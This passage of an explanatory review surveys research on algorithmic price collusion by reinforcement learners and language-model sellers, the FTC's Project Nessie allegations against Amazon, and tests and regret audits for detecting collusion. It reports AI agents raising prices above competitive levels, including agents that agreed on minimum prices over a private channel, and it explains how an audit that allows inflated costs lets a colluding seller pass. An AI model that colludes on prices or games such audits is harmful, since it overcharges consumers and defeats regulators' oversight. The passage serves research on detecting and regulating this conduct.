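Suppose the sellers now have no memory of past prices and care only about immediate profit. Each moves its profit estimate for the price it charged a tenth of the way toward the profit it earned. Both have mostly been charging 6, which they estimate earns 36. Occasional tests of the lower price have raised the estimate for that price to 35.7. The first seller tests the lower price again.

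| Round | Prices charged | First seller's estimates for 4 and 6 | Second seller's estimates for 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 6 | 36.13, 36.00 | 35.70, 34.80 |
| 2 | 4 and 4 | 35.72, 36.00 | 35.33, 34.80 |
| 3 | 6 and 4 | 35.72, 34.80 | 35.80, 34.80 |
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 35.35, 34.80 | 35.42, 34.80 |
| 5 | 4 and 4 | 35.01, 34.80 | 35.08, 34.80 |
| 6 | 4 and 4 | 34.71, 34.80 | 34.77, 34.80 |
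| 7 | 6 and 6 | 34.71, 34.92 | 34.77, 34.92 |

The test starts a short price war. While both sellers charge 4, each earns only 32, so their estimates of earnings at that price fall together and both return to 6 in the same round. Neither seller can see the other's price, so the low prices are not a punishment.

A seller that knew the demand model could avoid this mistake. Whenever both sellers charged 6, it could calculate that charging 4 would have earned 40, and update its estimate for 4 as well as for 6. According to Frick, Asker and colleagues (2022) studied sellers that learn this way and found that their prices typically converged to the Nash equilibrium.

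Similar errors can raise prices without reinforcement learning. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study sellers that fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. With two sellers, each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If the two prices rise and fall together, each seller seems from its data to sell 12 − p, so it charges 6, the monopoly price. Baek and colleagues prove that prices can become correlated in this way even if the sellers' initial random prices are independent. This happens when the sellers start with similar average prices on the same side of the Nash price.

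### An experiment on persistent partners

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested whether meeting the same rival repeatedly raises prices. They registered the experiment in September 2026, before the main runs. One possible explanation is coupling, which needs two sellers that keep meeting, but they chose it only after seeing most of the results.

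Each run had four sellers in 16 parallel two-seller markets and lasted 8,000 rounds. It used Calvano and colleagues' demand model with 33 possible prices. Sellers kept the same rival throughout in half of the runs and changed rivals at random, every 50 rounds on average, in the rest. Arslan and colleagues also varied whether sellers could see their rival's past prices and whether they could exchange short messages. They ran each of the eight combinations five times, for 40 runs in total. Each seller combined a small language model with a table of Q-values, and the table effectively set the price.

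After every 1,000 rounds, the researchers froze the sellers' policies, turned off experimentation, and measured profits once prices had settled. Keeping the same partner raised the collusion index by 0.27 on average (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs.

| Effect of a permanent partner on the index | Rival's prices visible | Rival's prices hidden |
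|---|---|---|
| Average over 8,000 rounds | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| At the end of 8,000 rounds | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |
| After a million rounds, with plain Q-learners | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The effect was clearest where sellers could not see their rival's prices and therefore could not punish a cut. Over the 8,000 rounds, the index in these markets averaged 0.53 for permanent partners and 0.23 for sellers that changed rivals. Random prices would give about 0.38, so profits rose for permanent partners and fell for the others. The settled prices were usually not equilibria. For 80% of the starting points tested with permanent partners, an immediate price cut would have been profitable and the rival would not have responded. Arslan and colleagues had not preregistered this split by visibility, so it is weaker evidence than the overall effect.

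Where rivals' prices were visible, a test for learned punishment was inconclusive once the researchers had allowed for ordinary best responses.

Follow-up experiments with plain Q-learners mostly fit the coupling explanation. The effect disappeared with only two sellers, because they could not change partners. It also disappeared, and reversed slightly, with learners that update all their estimates at once. One permanent partner raised the index by 0.23 compared with full rematching, but about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05, an increase that could be due to chance.

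Another possible explanation is that a seller that meets several rivals responds to their average behaviour, which is more competitive. Permanent partners did develop more similar value estimates than other pairs, but among plain Q-learners with hidden prices, about half of that similarity also appeared between sellers that had never met.

Hidden prices do not always lead to this result. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) also paired Q-learners permanently. Sellers that remembered only their own last one or two prices ended near the Nash price after a million periods. These sellers started by choosing entirely at random, whereas Arslan and colleagues' sellers started with 30% random choices and ended with about 0.25%. More experimentation may have prevented coupling, but the studies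 also differ in other ways.

### Conflicting results for policy gradients

Arslan and colleagues gave their sellers a Q-table because policy gradients alone had failed to produce collusion. In a simplified version without a language model, a basic policy gradient reached no collusive outcome at any of 265 final test points across 18 settings, while Q-learning did with the same table of states. To count as collusive, an outcome needed an index above 0.6, fairly equal profits and a pattern of punishment. When the researchers trained the language model alone with a policy gradient, the index was also low, at 0.18 for permanent partners and 0.11 for the others.

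Deng, Schiffer and Bichler found that PPO sellers set prices close to the Nash price in the same demand model. Deep Q-learning sellers earned slightly more, and table-based Q-learning sellers earned much more. The ranking was less clear in other markets. When sellers of identical products had limited capacity, the index was about 0.34 for PPO, 0.3 for deep Q-learning and 0.5 for table-based Q-learning.

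Frick studied *soft actor-critic*, which learns a bell curve of prices for each state and estimates the long-run value of each price. The algorithm must keep its prices somewhat random, but it can explore less in some states than in others. In 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each (almost six years if prices are set hourly), the index averaged 0.3 and ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6.

Frick then made one seller undercut its rival for a single period, which was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In those cases, the rival typically responded with a low price, and both sellers then gradually returned to high prices. However, 36% is not the share of simulations with collusion, because undercutting can be unprofitable without it. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, 41% of cuts were unprofitable because there was little to gain.

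In a footnote, Frick reports that PPO reached an index above 0.8 after only about 5,000 periods. These sellers charged high prices whatever their rival did, so they had not learned to punish price cuts.

*How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion* (Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested DDPG, the single-learner version of the policy-gradient method MADDPG described earlier. DDPG had the highest index of the reinforcement-learning methods compared, with 0.46 in the standard demand model and 0.51 in a market where customers differ in their distance from each seller. In a market with linear demand, its index was only 0.12. The table compares results from the standard demand model.

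| Study | Learning method | Periods | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng, Schiffer and Bichler | Q-learning with a table | 1,000,000 | About 0.6 |
| Deng, Schiffer and Bichler | Deep Q-learning | 100,000 | About 0.1 |
| Deng, Schiffer and Bichler | PPO | 100,000 | About 0 |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | About 0.3 |
| Frick | PPO | About 5,000 | Above 0.8 |
| Sravon and colleagues | Q-learning with a table | 10,000 | 0.36 |
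| Sravon and colleagues | Double deep Q-learning | 10,000 | 0.42 |
| Sravon and colleagues | DDPG | 10,000 | 0.46 |

Frick notes that sellers choosing prices uniformly at random would reach an index of about 0.4, which is more than his own sellers averaged, so an index near that level is not necessarily a sign of learning. Sravon and colleagues' Q-learners had time to visit each entry in their tables only about three times, and they still chose at random more than 20% of the time at the end. Their result of 0.36 may therefore reflect random prices more than collusion.

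This explanation fits DDPG less well, because DDPG could choose any price from 0 to 2, including prices below cost. Its price index was 0.56, and if both sellers had steadily charged the corresponding price, their profit index would have been well above 0.7. It was 0.46, which suggests that their prices differed or kept fluctuating.

### What could explain the conflict?

Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict its prices. PPO and basic policy gradients are *on-policy*, which means they learn from the prices their current policy chooses, while Q-learning, soft actor-critic and DDPG are *off-policy* and can also learn from experience gathered under older policies. PPO appears at both ends of the table, and deep Q-learning, which is off-policy, came close to the Nash price in one of the two studies.

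The distinction between off-policy and on-policy methods fits better with which sellers learn to punish price cuts. Table-based Q-learning and soft actor-critic, both off-policy, learned to do so in some simulations, while the on-policy sellers tested by Arslan and colleagues and by Frick did not. However, all the off-policy methods here also estimate the value of each price, and the on-policy methods do not, so these studies cannot show which difference matters. Arslan and colleagues' experiment gives some support to value estimates as the explanation, because switching off the language model's influence on prices did not change the effect of permanent partners in the one setting they tested.

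Deng, Schiffer and Bichler suggest that deep Q-learning avoids collusion because it trains on randomly selected past experience, which breaks up the sequences that help sellers settle on a high price. But soft actor-critic and DDPG also learn from stored experience, and both earned higher profits than deep Q-learning in that study.

Training length could explain some of the conflict. PPO had a high index after 5,000 periods in one study and a low one after 100,000 in another, and the two deep Q-learning results show the same pattern. Perhaps these sellers charge high prices early on and only later learn to undercut. But soft actor-critic's prices fell first and then rose, and Arslan and colleagues' policy gradient was already near the Nash price after at most 8,000 rounds. The available prices may also matter, because Frick's sellers could choose any price within a range, while Deng, Schiffer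 and Bichler's had only 15 options. Running the same PPO sellers for 5,000 and 100,000 periods, with both types of price choice, would help separate these explanations.

### What gradient learners can reach in theory

A policy gradient might be able to sustain collusion even if it fails to find it. Chica and colleagues describe earlier work by Possnig (2023) on sellers that repeatedly choose quantities and learn both a policy and the values of their actions. These sellers reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability if they condition their choices on more than the last period's price.

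*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), co-written by Possnig, studies Q-learning and several gradient methods when players remember a limited number of past rounds. It shows that players can learn, with probability as close to 1 as desired, any strict equilibrium (one in which a player would lose by deviating) whose punishments each player would want to carry out. The outcomes they can learn correspond closely to those in the *folk theorem*, which says that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of payoffs in repeated games, including competitive and collusive ones.

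Learning from a single starting point cannot lead to each of these equilibria with near certainty, so the outcome must depend on where learning starts. The theorem shows that learning can reach these equilibria, but not how likely each one is. By contrast, the learning rule in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* favours particular equilibria.

In Arslan and colleagues' experiments, policy-gradient sellers that started in a collusive equilibrium stayed there at all 80 test points when their choices had little randomness, but left it in all five runs when their choices were more random. A firm that started its software with a collusive strategy could therefore get a different result from one that let it learn from scratch. Frick's simulations use large neural networks and random policies, and he cautions that Possnig's earlier results do not extend to them.

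### What a designated leader might change

Few of these studies have a seller that is always the leader. Calvano and colleagues mention earlier theory and laboratory evidence that price commitment may make coordination easier. Frick reports preliminary, unpublished results for sequential pricing with a price leader, in which profits were higher and sellers more often played best responses to each other. But no study here compares learning sellers with and without a permanent leader with everything else kept the same.

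Two of Deng, Schiffer and Bichler's experiments come close to a leader-follower game. In one, Q-learning sellers had different learning rates. When the difference was large, the faster learner charged less and earned more, as followers do in the earlier examples of price leadership. In the other, they trained a Q-learning seller, froze its policy and let a deep-learning rival adapt to it. The frozen seller was effectively the leader, although its training had not accounted for how this rival would respond. It charged about 1.8 against deep Q-learning, which learned to charge about 1.6.

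The best response to a fixed price of 1.8 in this market is about 1.61, so the follower may simply have been best-responding. At prices of 1.8 and 1.6, the collusion index is about −0.05 for the leader and 1.23 for the follower, or 0.59 on average, which is about as high as for two Q-learners that train together.

A price leader can raise the index considerably without collusion. If one seller in the standard demand model commits to its best price and the other best-responds, the leader charges about 1.64 and the follower about 1.54. Their indices are then about 0.12 and 0.63. The average of the two, 0.38, is above the average for Frick's soft actor-critic sellers. An index of 0.38 among sellers with a permanent leader would therefore not be enough on its own to show that they were colluding.

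It is also unclear whether coupling would survive if the leader learned much more slowly than the follower. In the example above, the sellers return to the high price together because their estimates fall at the same speed. A slow leader's estimates would lag behind the follower's, so the two might not return together.

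## Do price leaders emerge among language-model sellers and in real markets?

In the experiments described so far, a seller led because researchers made it move first, learn more slowly or stop learning. In experiments with sellers run by large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, a leader emerged without anyone assigning the role. The evidence from real markets is thinner, and the clearest example is an allegation that Amazon disputes.

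### Four models in one market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran the first well-known experiment of this kind. Two sellers set prices for 300 periods in Calvano and colleagues' demand model. GPT-4 ran both sellers, so neither had an obvious reason to lead. Prices soon rose above the Nash level, although the sellers could not communicate and their instructions did not mention coordination. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went.

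*Who Leads and Who Collects* extends this design to four sellers and four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each was the cheapest version its provider offered, with reasoning off or at the minimum. In each round, a seller saw a table of the last 20 rounds and two notes of up to 40 words that it had written the round before. All four then set prices simultaneously. With four sellers and a unit cost of 1, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

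The study tested 11 market compositions, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The results below cover the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed noticeably in at most five of those rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
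| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| 2 DeepSeek, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| 1 of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Gemini sellers kept prices up, and replacing two of four DeepSeek sellers with them raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73. DeepSeek sellers were the most active undercutters. In the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut a DeepSeek seller, that seller cut its own price in the next round 63% of the time.

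Gemini sellers usually led by opening high and settling on a price early, rather than by raising prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price, so prices in their markets first had to fall. Gemini sellers changed their price in half of the first 30 rounds but in only 8% of later ones. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half its Nash profit.

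GPT sellers kept shifting their prices toward the price of whichever rival had moved last, and two of them were enough to keep prices from settling in most markets. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. A buyer who needs a stable price signal could therefore be worse off with one seller whose price keeps changing than with several different sellers whose prices are steady.

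The evidence on mixing models is weaker than the table suggests. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Most of the effects of individual mixtures are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven tests.

### Why leading costs the leader

In every two-model market, the model with the higher average price earned less.

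| Higher earner | Price | Index | Lower earner | Price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.07 | 0.95 | Gemini | 2.09 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 1.79 | 0.87 | Gemini | 1.85 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 1.53 | 0.39 | Claude | 1.59 | 0.27 |
| Gemini | 2.05 | 0.52 | GPT | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Claude | 1.50 | 0.25 | GPT | 1.60 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 0.26 | GPT | 1.63 | −0.48 |

DeepSeek therefore ranks first, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. *Who Leads and Who Collects* states that the same order appears in the market with one seller of each type, but in its figures for that market, Claude (0.16) is ahead of DeepSeek (0.12).

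A small price difference can produce a large profit gap. If two sellers charge 1.85 and two charge 1.79, the demand model implies that the first two earn 0.167 each per round and the other two earn 0.197 each. This profit difference is about a quarter of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit. It persisted because Gemini sellers rarely responded to undercutting. After round 30, they cut their price in the round following a new undercut only 22% of the time.

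The Gemini sellers still did better than they would have under strong competition. Their index was 0.59 alongside DeepSeek, well above the 0.24 for sellers in all-DeepSeek markets. As in the earlier duopoly with a price leader, leaders earn more than they would by competing, but less than followers.

This makes the arrangement fragile. In the example above, a seller charging 1.85 could cut its price to 1.50 and earn 0.249, about 50% more, if the others did not react. A patient seller might hold its price because a price war could push everyone's profit down to 0.08. But late in the runs, each of the four models responded to at most about a third of new undercuts by cutting its own price. A seller that tried a lower price would therefore often have profited, and prices stayed high mainly because the sellers had stopped trying lower ones.

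This was quite durable within the experiment. In a pilot with 300 rounds, results in the last 50 rounds were almost the same as in rounds 151 to 200. A real firm, however, can notice that its rivals earn more and switch to a model that undercuts. If both owners of Gemini sellers switched to DeepSeek, all the sellers would be DeepSeek and the two owners' index would fall from 0.59 to about 0.24. Each owner might still hope that the other would keep leading. Providers also replace their models every few months, and a new version may open at a different price.

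### Leaders in other language-model markets

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a price leader emerged when a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 competed with a 14-billion-parameter version. The larger model anchored the price and the smaller one followed. Their prices ended 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as the 22% reached by two identical sellers, but took much longer to settle.

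Other differences between sellers weakened coordination. When one seller planned ahead and the other cared only about immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level. When one had less data about its rival's past prices, they were 7% above it. A language model's high prices were of little use as signals to a Q-learning seller, which does not interpret them that way. Prices for this pair were only 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner was frozen and 8% if it kept learning, and the two never reached sustained collusion within 1,000 periods.

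The number of sellers also mattered, though not consistently. Keppo and colleagues found prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the four DeepSeek sellers' final prices were about 13% above that level, but the four Claude sellers' were 44% above it. The choice of model may therefore matter as much as the number of competitors.

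Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight AI agents with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. This was explicit collusion, so it is weak evidence about leadership through prices alone. Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

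Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it reports neither the price level nor who moved first. Sellers of identical products would also match each other's prices if they were competing hard.

### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

The sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* adapted only through the text they were given, which consisted of the table and their own short notes. Their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a language model responds to text, never changed during a run. Once prices have stayed the same for 20 rounds, the table contains no evidence of what any other price would earn. This could keep a high price in place, much as the end of experimentation does for Q-learners, although a seller's notes may preserve some of what it learned earlier.

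Results from sellers that adapt within a prompt do not show what sellers trained on their own profits would do, because training the weights can lead to different prices. When Arslan and colleagues trained a language model with a policy gradient, its prices stayed fairly close to the Nash level.

A firm can also train a seller in advance and then freeze it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory experiment with 300 people and offered such a seller to all but a control group of 100, who had to set prices themselves. Two firms chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and the cheaper one sold to all 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4. The algorithm, a Q-learner, had learned to charge 4 as long as both firms did. It answered a price cut by charging 1, then returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1.

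A rival earns more over two rounds by following this algorithm than by undercutting it. Charging 4 in both rounds earns 120 each round, while cutting to 3 earns 180 and then 30. Because the algorithm is frozen, it can commit to a high price, but people undercut it anyway, and those who could override its advice often did. By the last of five games, prices were lower in the groups that could use the algorithm than in the control group.

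### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied pricing software that became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if it showed several of these shifts at about the same time.

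Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when its local market is changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's brand to predict adoption by the station, since a head office's decision should depend little on conditions in one town. The method fails if brands that adopted the software also made other changes that affected margins.

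In places with two competing stations, margins rose when both had adopted the software but not when only one had. A 2020 working-paper version estimated the increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both had adopted. Margins did not rise at stations with no nearby competitor, so the software seems to have affected competition instead of just helping each station find a better price.

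The German result fits better with two programs that react to each other, through either written rules or learned collusion, than with Brown and MacKay's model of price leadership. In that model, prices rise only if one firm's software is faster, which is not the German pattern. Keppo and colleagues suggest that coordination may require similar algorithms, which would also explain why one adopter was not enough.

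### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon deliberately acted as a price leader. According to the complaint, as quoted by GeekWire, an algorithm codenamed Project Nessie identified products for which Amazon predicted that other online stores would follow a price increase, raised their prices, and kept them high once the other stores had followed. Courthouse News reports that this allegedly took place from 2014 to 2019. The FTC also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off at times of outside scrutiny and that Nessie produced more than $1 billion in excess profit (Fortune, 2023).

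Amazon's spokesman Tim Doyle replied that the allegations "grossly mischaracterize this tool", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He said that Nessie was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from pushing some prices unsustainably low, and that the company had scrapped it years earlier because it did not work as intended. Both accounts describe software that kept some prices higher than matching alone would have, but they differ on its purpose and success.

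According to the complaint, as quoted in ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*, Amazon estimated that Nessie contributed $334 million to its 2018 profit, including nearly $57 million from books. This is consistent with the finding that leaders earn less than followers. The estimate compares Amazon's profit with what it would have earned without Nessie, and the other stores may have gained more relative to their size.

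A leader also gains much more if its rivals match its price than if they best-respond. In the earlier duopoly, leading adds only 0.14 to the Nash profit of 32 if the rival best-responds, but adds 4 if the rival's software copies every price. Choosing only products where rivals were likely to follow would therefore have removed much of the cost of leading. In that case the leadership would have been designed, and the followers might have used only a matching rule.

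No court has decided whether the allegations about Nessie are true. In 2024, Judge John Chun let the FTC's wider case against Amazon proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). Law360 reported in March 2025 that New Jersey and Pennsylvania had permanently lost claims over an Amazon "price hike project", which was probably Nessie.

The trial, once planned for October 2026, is now due to start on March 29, 2027, and the judge will decide it without a jury. Amazon and the FTC have disputed whether to keep that date, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. Both sides answered each other's pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, and replies are due on December 23, according to Rhodes (2026) in *Price Fixing*. The FTC's estimate that Amazon raises consumer prices by more than $11 billion a year concerns Amazon's pricing rules for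 marketplace sellers, a separate part of the case.

### What field data cannot show

Price records show how a seller reacts but not why. A station that matches its rival within minutes may be using a rule a manager wrote, a policy a Q-learner found, or a setting the software supplier recommends to all its customers. Normann and colleagues cite Harrington's argument that competing firms often get their pricing software from the same supplier. If so, prices could rise together because of the supplier's design, without the programs learning about each other. Normann and colleagues also cite a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software described their algorithms as self-learning, but that label does not specify the learning method or how often the software retrains.

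The year's delay in the German data has the same problem, because it might reflect slow learning by the software or managers adjusting its settings. The adoption dates are also estimates, based on changes in pricing behaviour.

Field data on pricing by language models hardly exist yet. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that such uses are too recent to have produced public data at scale. Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a leader from prices alone, because a seller that raises its price first may just have noticed a cost increase before its rivals. The allegations about Nessie rest partly on Amazon's own profit estimate, which outsiders could not have learned from posted prices.

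## How can one tell collusion from a follower's ordinary response?

When a seller cuts its price and its rival does the same, the rival may be punishing the cut or just protecting its own sales. Posted prices can look the same in both cases. Researchers who have the pricing software can test it directly, but economists disagree about what collusion means, and therefore about what counts as evidence of it.

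### Two views of collusion

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward firms for keeping prices above the competitive level and punish them for failing to do so. Harrington does not think high prices alone are enough, because firms could also get them by lobbying for a legal minimum price. A firm can raise its own price without help, but getting rivals to raise theirs is harder, and the rewards and punishments achieve this.

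Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues also use this definition in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023). They call high prices "spurious" collusion if sellers keep them only because they have missed a chance to earn more. In their simulations, two Q-learners sold identical products with a unit cost of 1 to buyers who would pay up to 2. Sellers without memory ended up pricing well above cost if their initial value estimates were far too high. With neutral initial estimates and random experimentation, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

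Sellers that experimented at random and could remember the last period's prices priced competitively if they were impatient, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profit if they were patient enough. Real punishment would produce this pattern, because future losses cannot deter a seller that ignores the future. Retraining sellers with a low discount factor is therefore a useful check for collusion.

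Arunachaleswaran and colleagues dispute that high prices must come from either threats or mistakes. Their evidence is the market described earlier, in which a no-regret algorithm faces a rival that draws its prices from a fixed distribution. They attribute the high prices there to commitment, because a firm that installs an algorithm commits to how it will price. They suggest that the definition of collusion may need widening.

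Their example shows that sellers can keep prices high without making threats or failing to optimise. But an ordinary price leader also raises prices through commitment, so a wider definition could easily include conduct that most people would consider competitive. The strict definition avoids this but excludes some markets where buyers pay almost the monopoly price.

### Forcing a price cut

The standard test for punishment comes from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study. Arslan and colleagues ran it as follows:

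1. Freeze both sellers' policies and let them play for 40 rounds without experimenting, so that prices settle.
2. Make two copies of the market. Leave one alone, and in the other force one seller to charge four price steps less than its rival.
3. Run both copies for 25 rounds and add up the differences in the rival's price between them.

A seller that only best-responds will also cut its price when its rival does. In the duopoly used earlier, a seller's best response is 3 plus a quarter of its rival's price, so a forced cut of 1.5 lowers the rival's price by 0.375 even if the rival has no punishment strategy. Arslan and colleagues therefore calculate how a best-responding seller would have reacted to the same prices, and subtract that from the observed reaction. This also works for a slow follower. If the follower closes half of the gap to its best response each round, it cuts its price by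 about 0.19, then 0.09, and so on, and these cuts still add up to 0.375.

In three of the four conditions in which sellers could see their rival's prices, ordinary best responses accounted for 32% to 50% of the apparent punishment. In the fourth, they accounted for more than 100% of it. These figures exclude the 43% of tests in which the rival's software could not detect the price cut. The software sorted prices into four bands, and in those tests the price stayed in the same band after the cut.

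The correction can also remove part of a real punishment. Suppose two sellers charge 6 and respond to any cut by both charging 4 for two periods. If one seller cuts its price to 4.5 for one period, its rival then lowers its own price by 2 for two periods, a total response of 4. But the seller that made the cut also charges 4 during the punishment, so a best-responding rival would have lowered its price by 0.375 once and by 0.5 twice, or 1.375 in total. The correction subtracts this 1.375, about a third of the response, even though the whole response was punishment.

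If the remainder is clearly positive, the rival did more than best-respond, though it may only have overreacted. Punishment is still possible if the remainder is small.

### Does the response deter price cuts?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market from Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study and then froze their strategies. When one learner was forced to cut its price, its rival also lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006.

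Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51. This response is odd for a strategy meant to keep prices high, and Harrington's simplest example punishes only prices below the collusive level. But Calvano and colleagues argued in 2023 that punishing price increases is still genuine collusion, because some standard punishment strategies also punish them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that this result alone does not rule out a punishment scheme.

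They also question whether a return to high prices is good evidence of collusion. In 914 pairs of sellers, play ended in the same pattern whichever of the 225 possible combinations of last period's prices it started from, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs with random value estimates returned to their earlier prices in 70% of tests, though more slowly.

In another test, each seller faced a scripted rival that charged a high price until someone undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77% undercut this rival within four periods and never went back to the high price. These sellers had not learned a general rule of avoiding punishment. They might still have learned to avoid punishment by their own training partner, so the researchers also calculated whether undercutting that partner would be profitable.

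Cutting the price for one period and then returning to the old policy lost money in 92% of pairs. But the best sequence of prices against a partner whose policy was held fixed increased a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study. The partner's response therefore deters a brief cut but not a well-planned series of price changes. But a seller must know its partner's whole policy to find the best sequence, so a weaker response might deter a real firm.

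### Giving sellers new partners

If sellers have learned a general strategy for keeping prices high, it should also work with a new partner trained in the same kind of market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing sellers from separate training runs, with learning switched off. The price-based collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They also describe an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues in which sellers kept learning after changing partners. In that test, the profit-based index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then partly recovered.

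Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices were a convention between two particular sellers, not a strategy that either could use against other sellers. The original pair could still have been colluding, because members of a human cartel may also compete with outsiders, with whom they have no understanding.

A fall in profit may also reflect the general difficulty of facing a stranger. Arslan and colleagues tested this with plain Q-learners that could see their rivals' prices. When these sellers met a stranger, the index fell by 0.28 for those trained with a permanent partner and by 0.18 for those trained with several partners, a difference that could be due to chance.

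The test can also miss high prices that arose from coupling, where two sellers' value estimates rise together during training. When Arslan and colleagues swapped the partners of sellers that could not see their rival's prices, the index fell by only 0.02. A frozen seller that cannot see its rival charges the same prices whoever it faces. To detect coupling, researchers need to change partners during training. Arslan and colleagues did this in their main experiment and found that permanent partners earned higher profits.

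### Auditing regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose treating a seller as non-collusive if its prices are close to best responses to the market it faces. They measure this with the seller's swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, and do not look for punishment.

A test for ordinary regret can miss collusion. In one example, a seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. Charging all buyers a single price would not earn the seller more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so it has swap regret.

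For each round, the audit needs the price the seller posted, the number of units it sold, and the probability that its software would choose each possible price. It also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost, but not the source code or rivals' prices. To estimate demand at prices the seller did not post, the audit gives more weight to sales at rare prices. If the software charges 5 with probability 0.1 and the seller sells 4 units at that price, the audit records 4 / 0.1 = 40 units for each round at that price and zero for every other round, so the average is the correct 4 units.

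Estimating regret can take an enormous amount of data. If a seller has ten possible prices and uses each at least 1% of the time, it takes about 6.8 billion rounds under the paper's formula to estimate regret to within 5% of the highest possible revenue with 95% confidence. This is the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, no longer require sellers to try every price. For untried prices, their audit uses the demand that would make the seller's regret highest while still fitting the data. A seller therefore cannot pass just because it never tested a lower price.

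A colluding seller can still pass if the audit allows for costs that are too high. If both sellers in the earlier duopoly charge 6, each could earn more by charging 4.50, because their true cost is zero. But with a unit cost of 3, a price of 6 would be a best response, so both would pass if the regulator considered that cost plausible. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learners, whose regret fell from high to low when the permitted costs extended far above the true one. The audit can also fail a seller that prices badly without colluding, which the researchers consider acceptable because good pricing algorithms are readily available.

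Auditing only one seller can be misleading. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the seller that runs the learning algorithm can pass the audit while buyers pay nearly the monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues reply that the other seller would fail, and that two sellers cannot both have vanishing swap regret while charging supracompetitive prices. The audit therefore has to cover every seller. It also has to use accurate costs.

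### Choosing a fair benchmark for a leader

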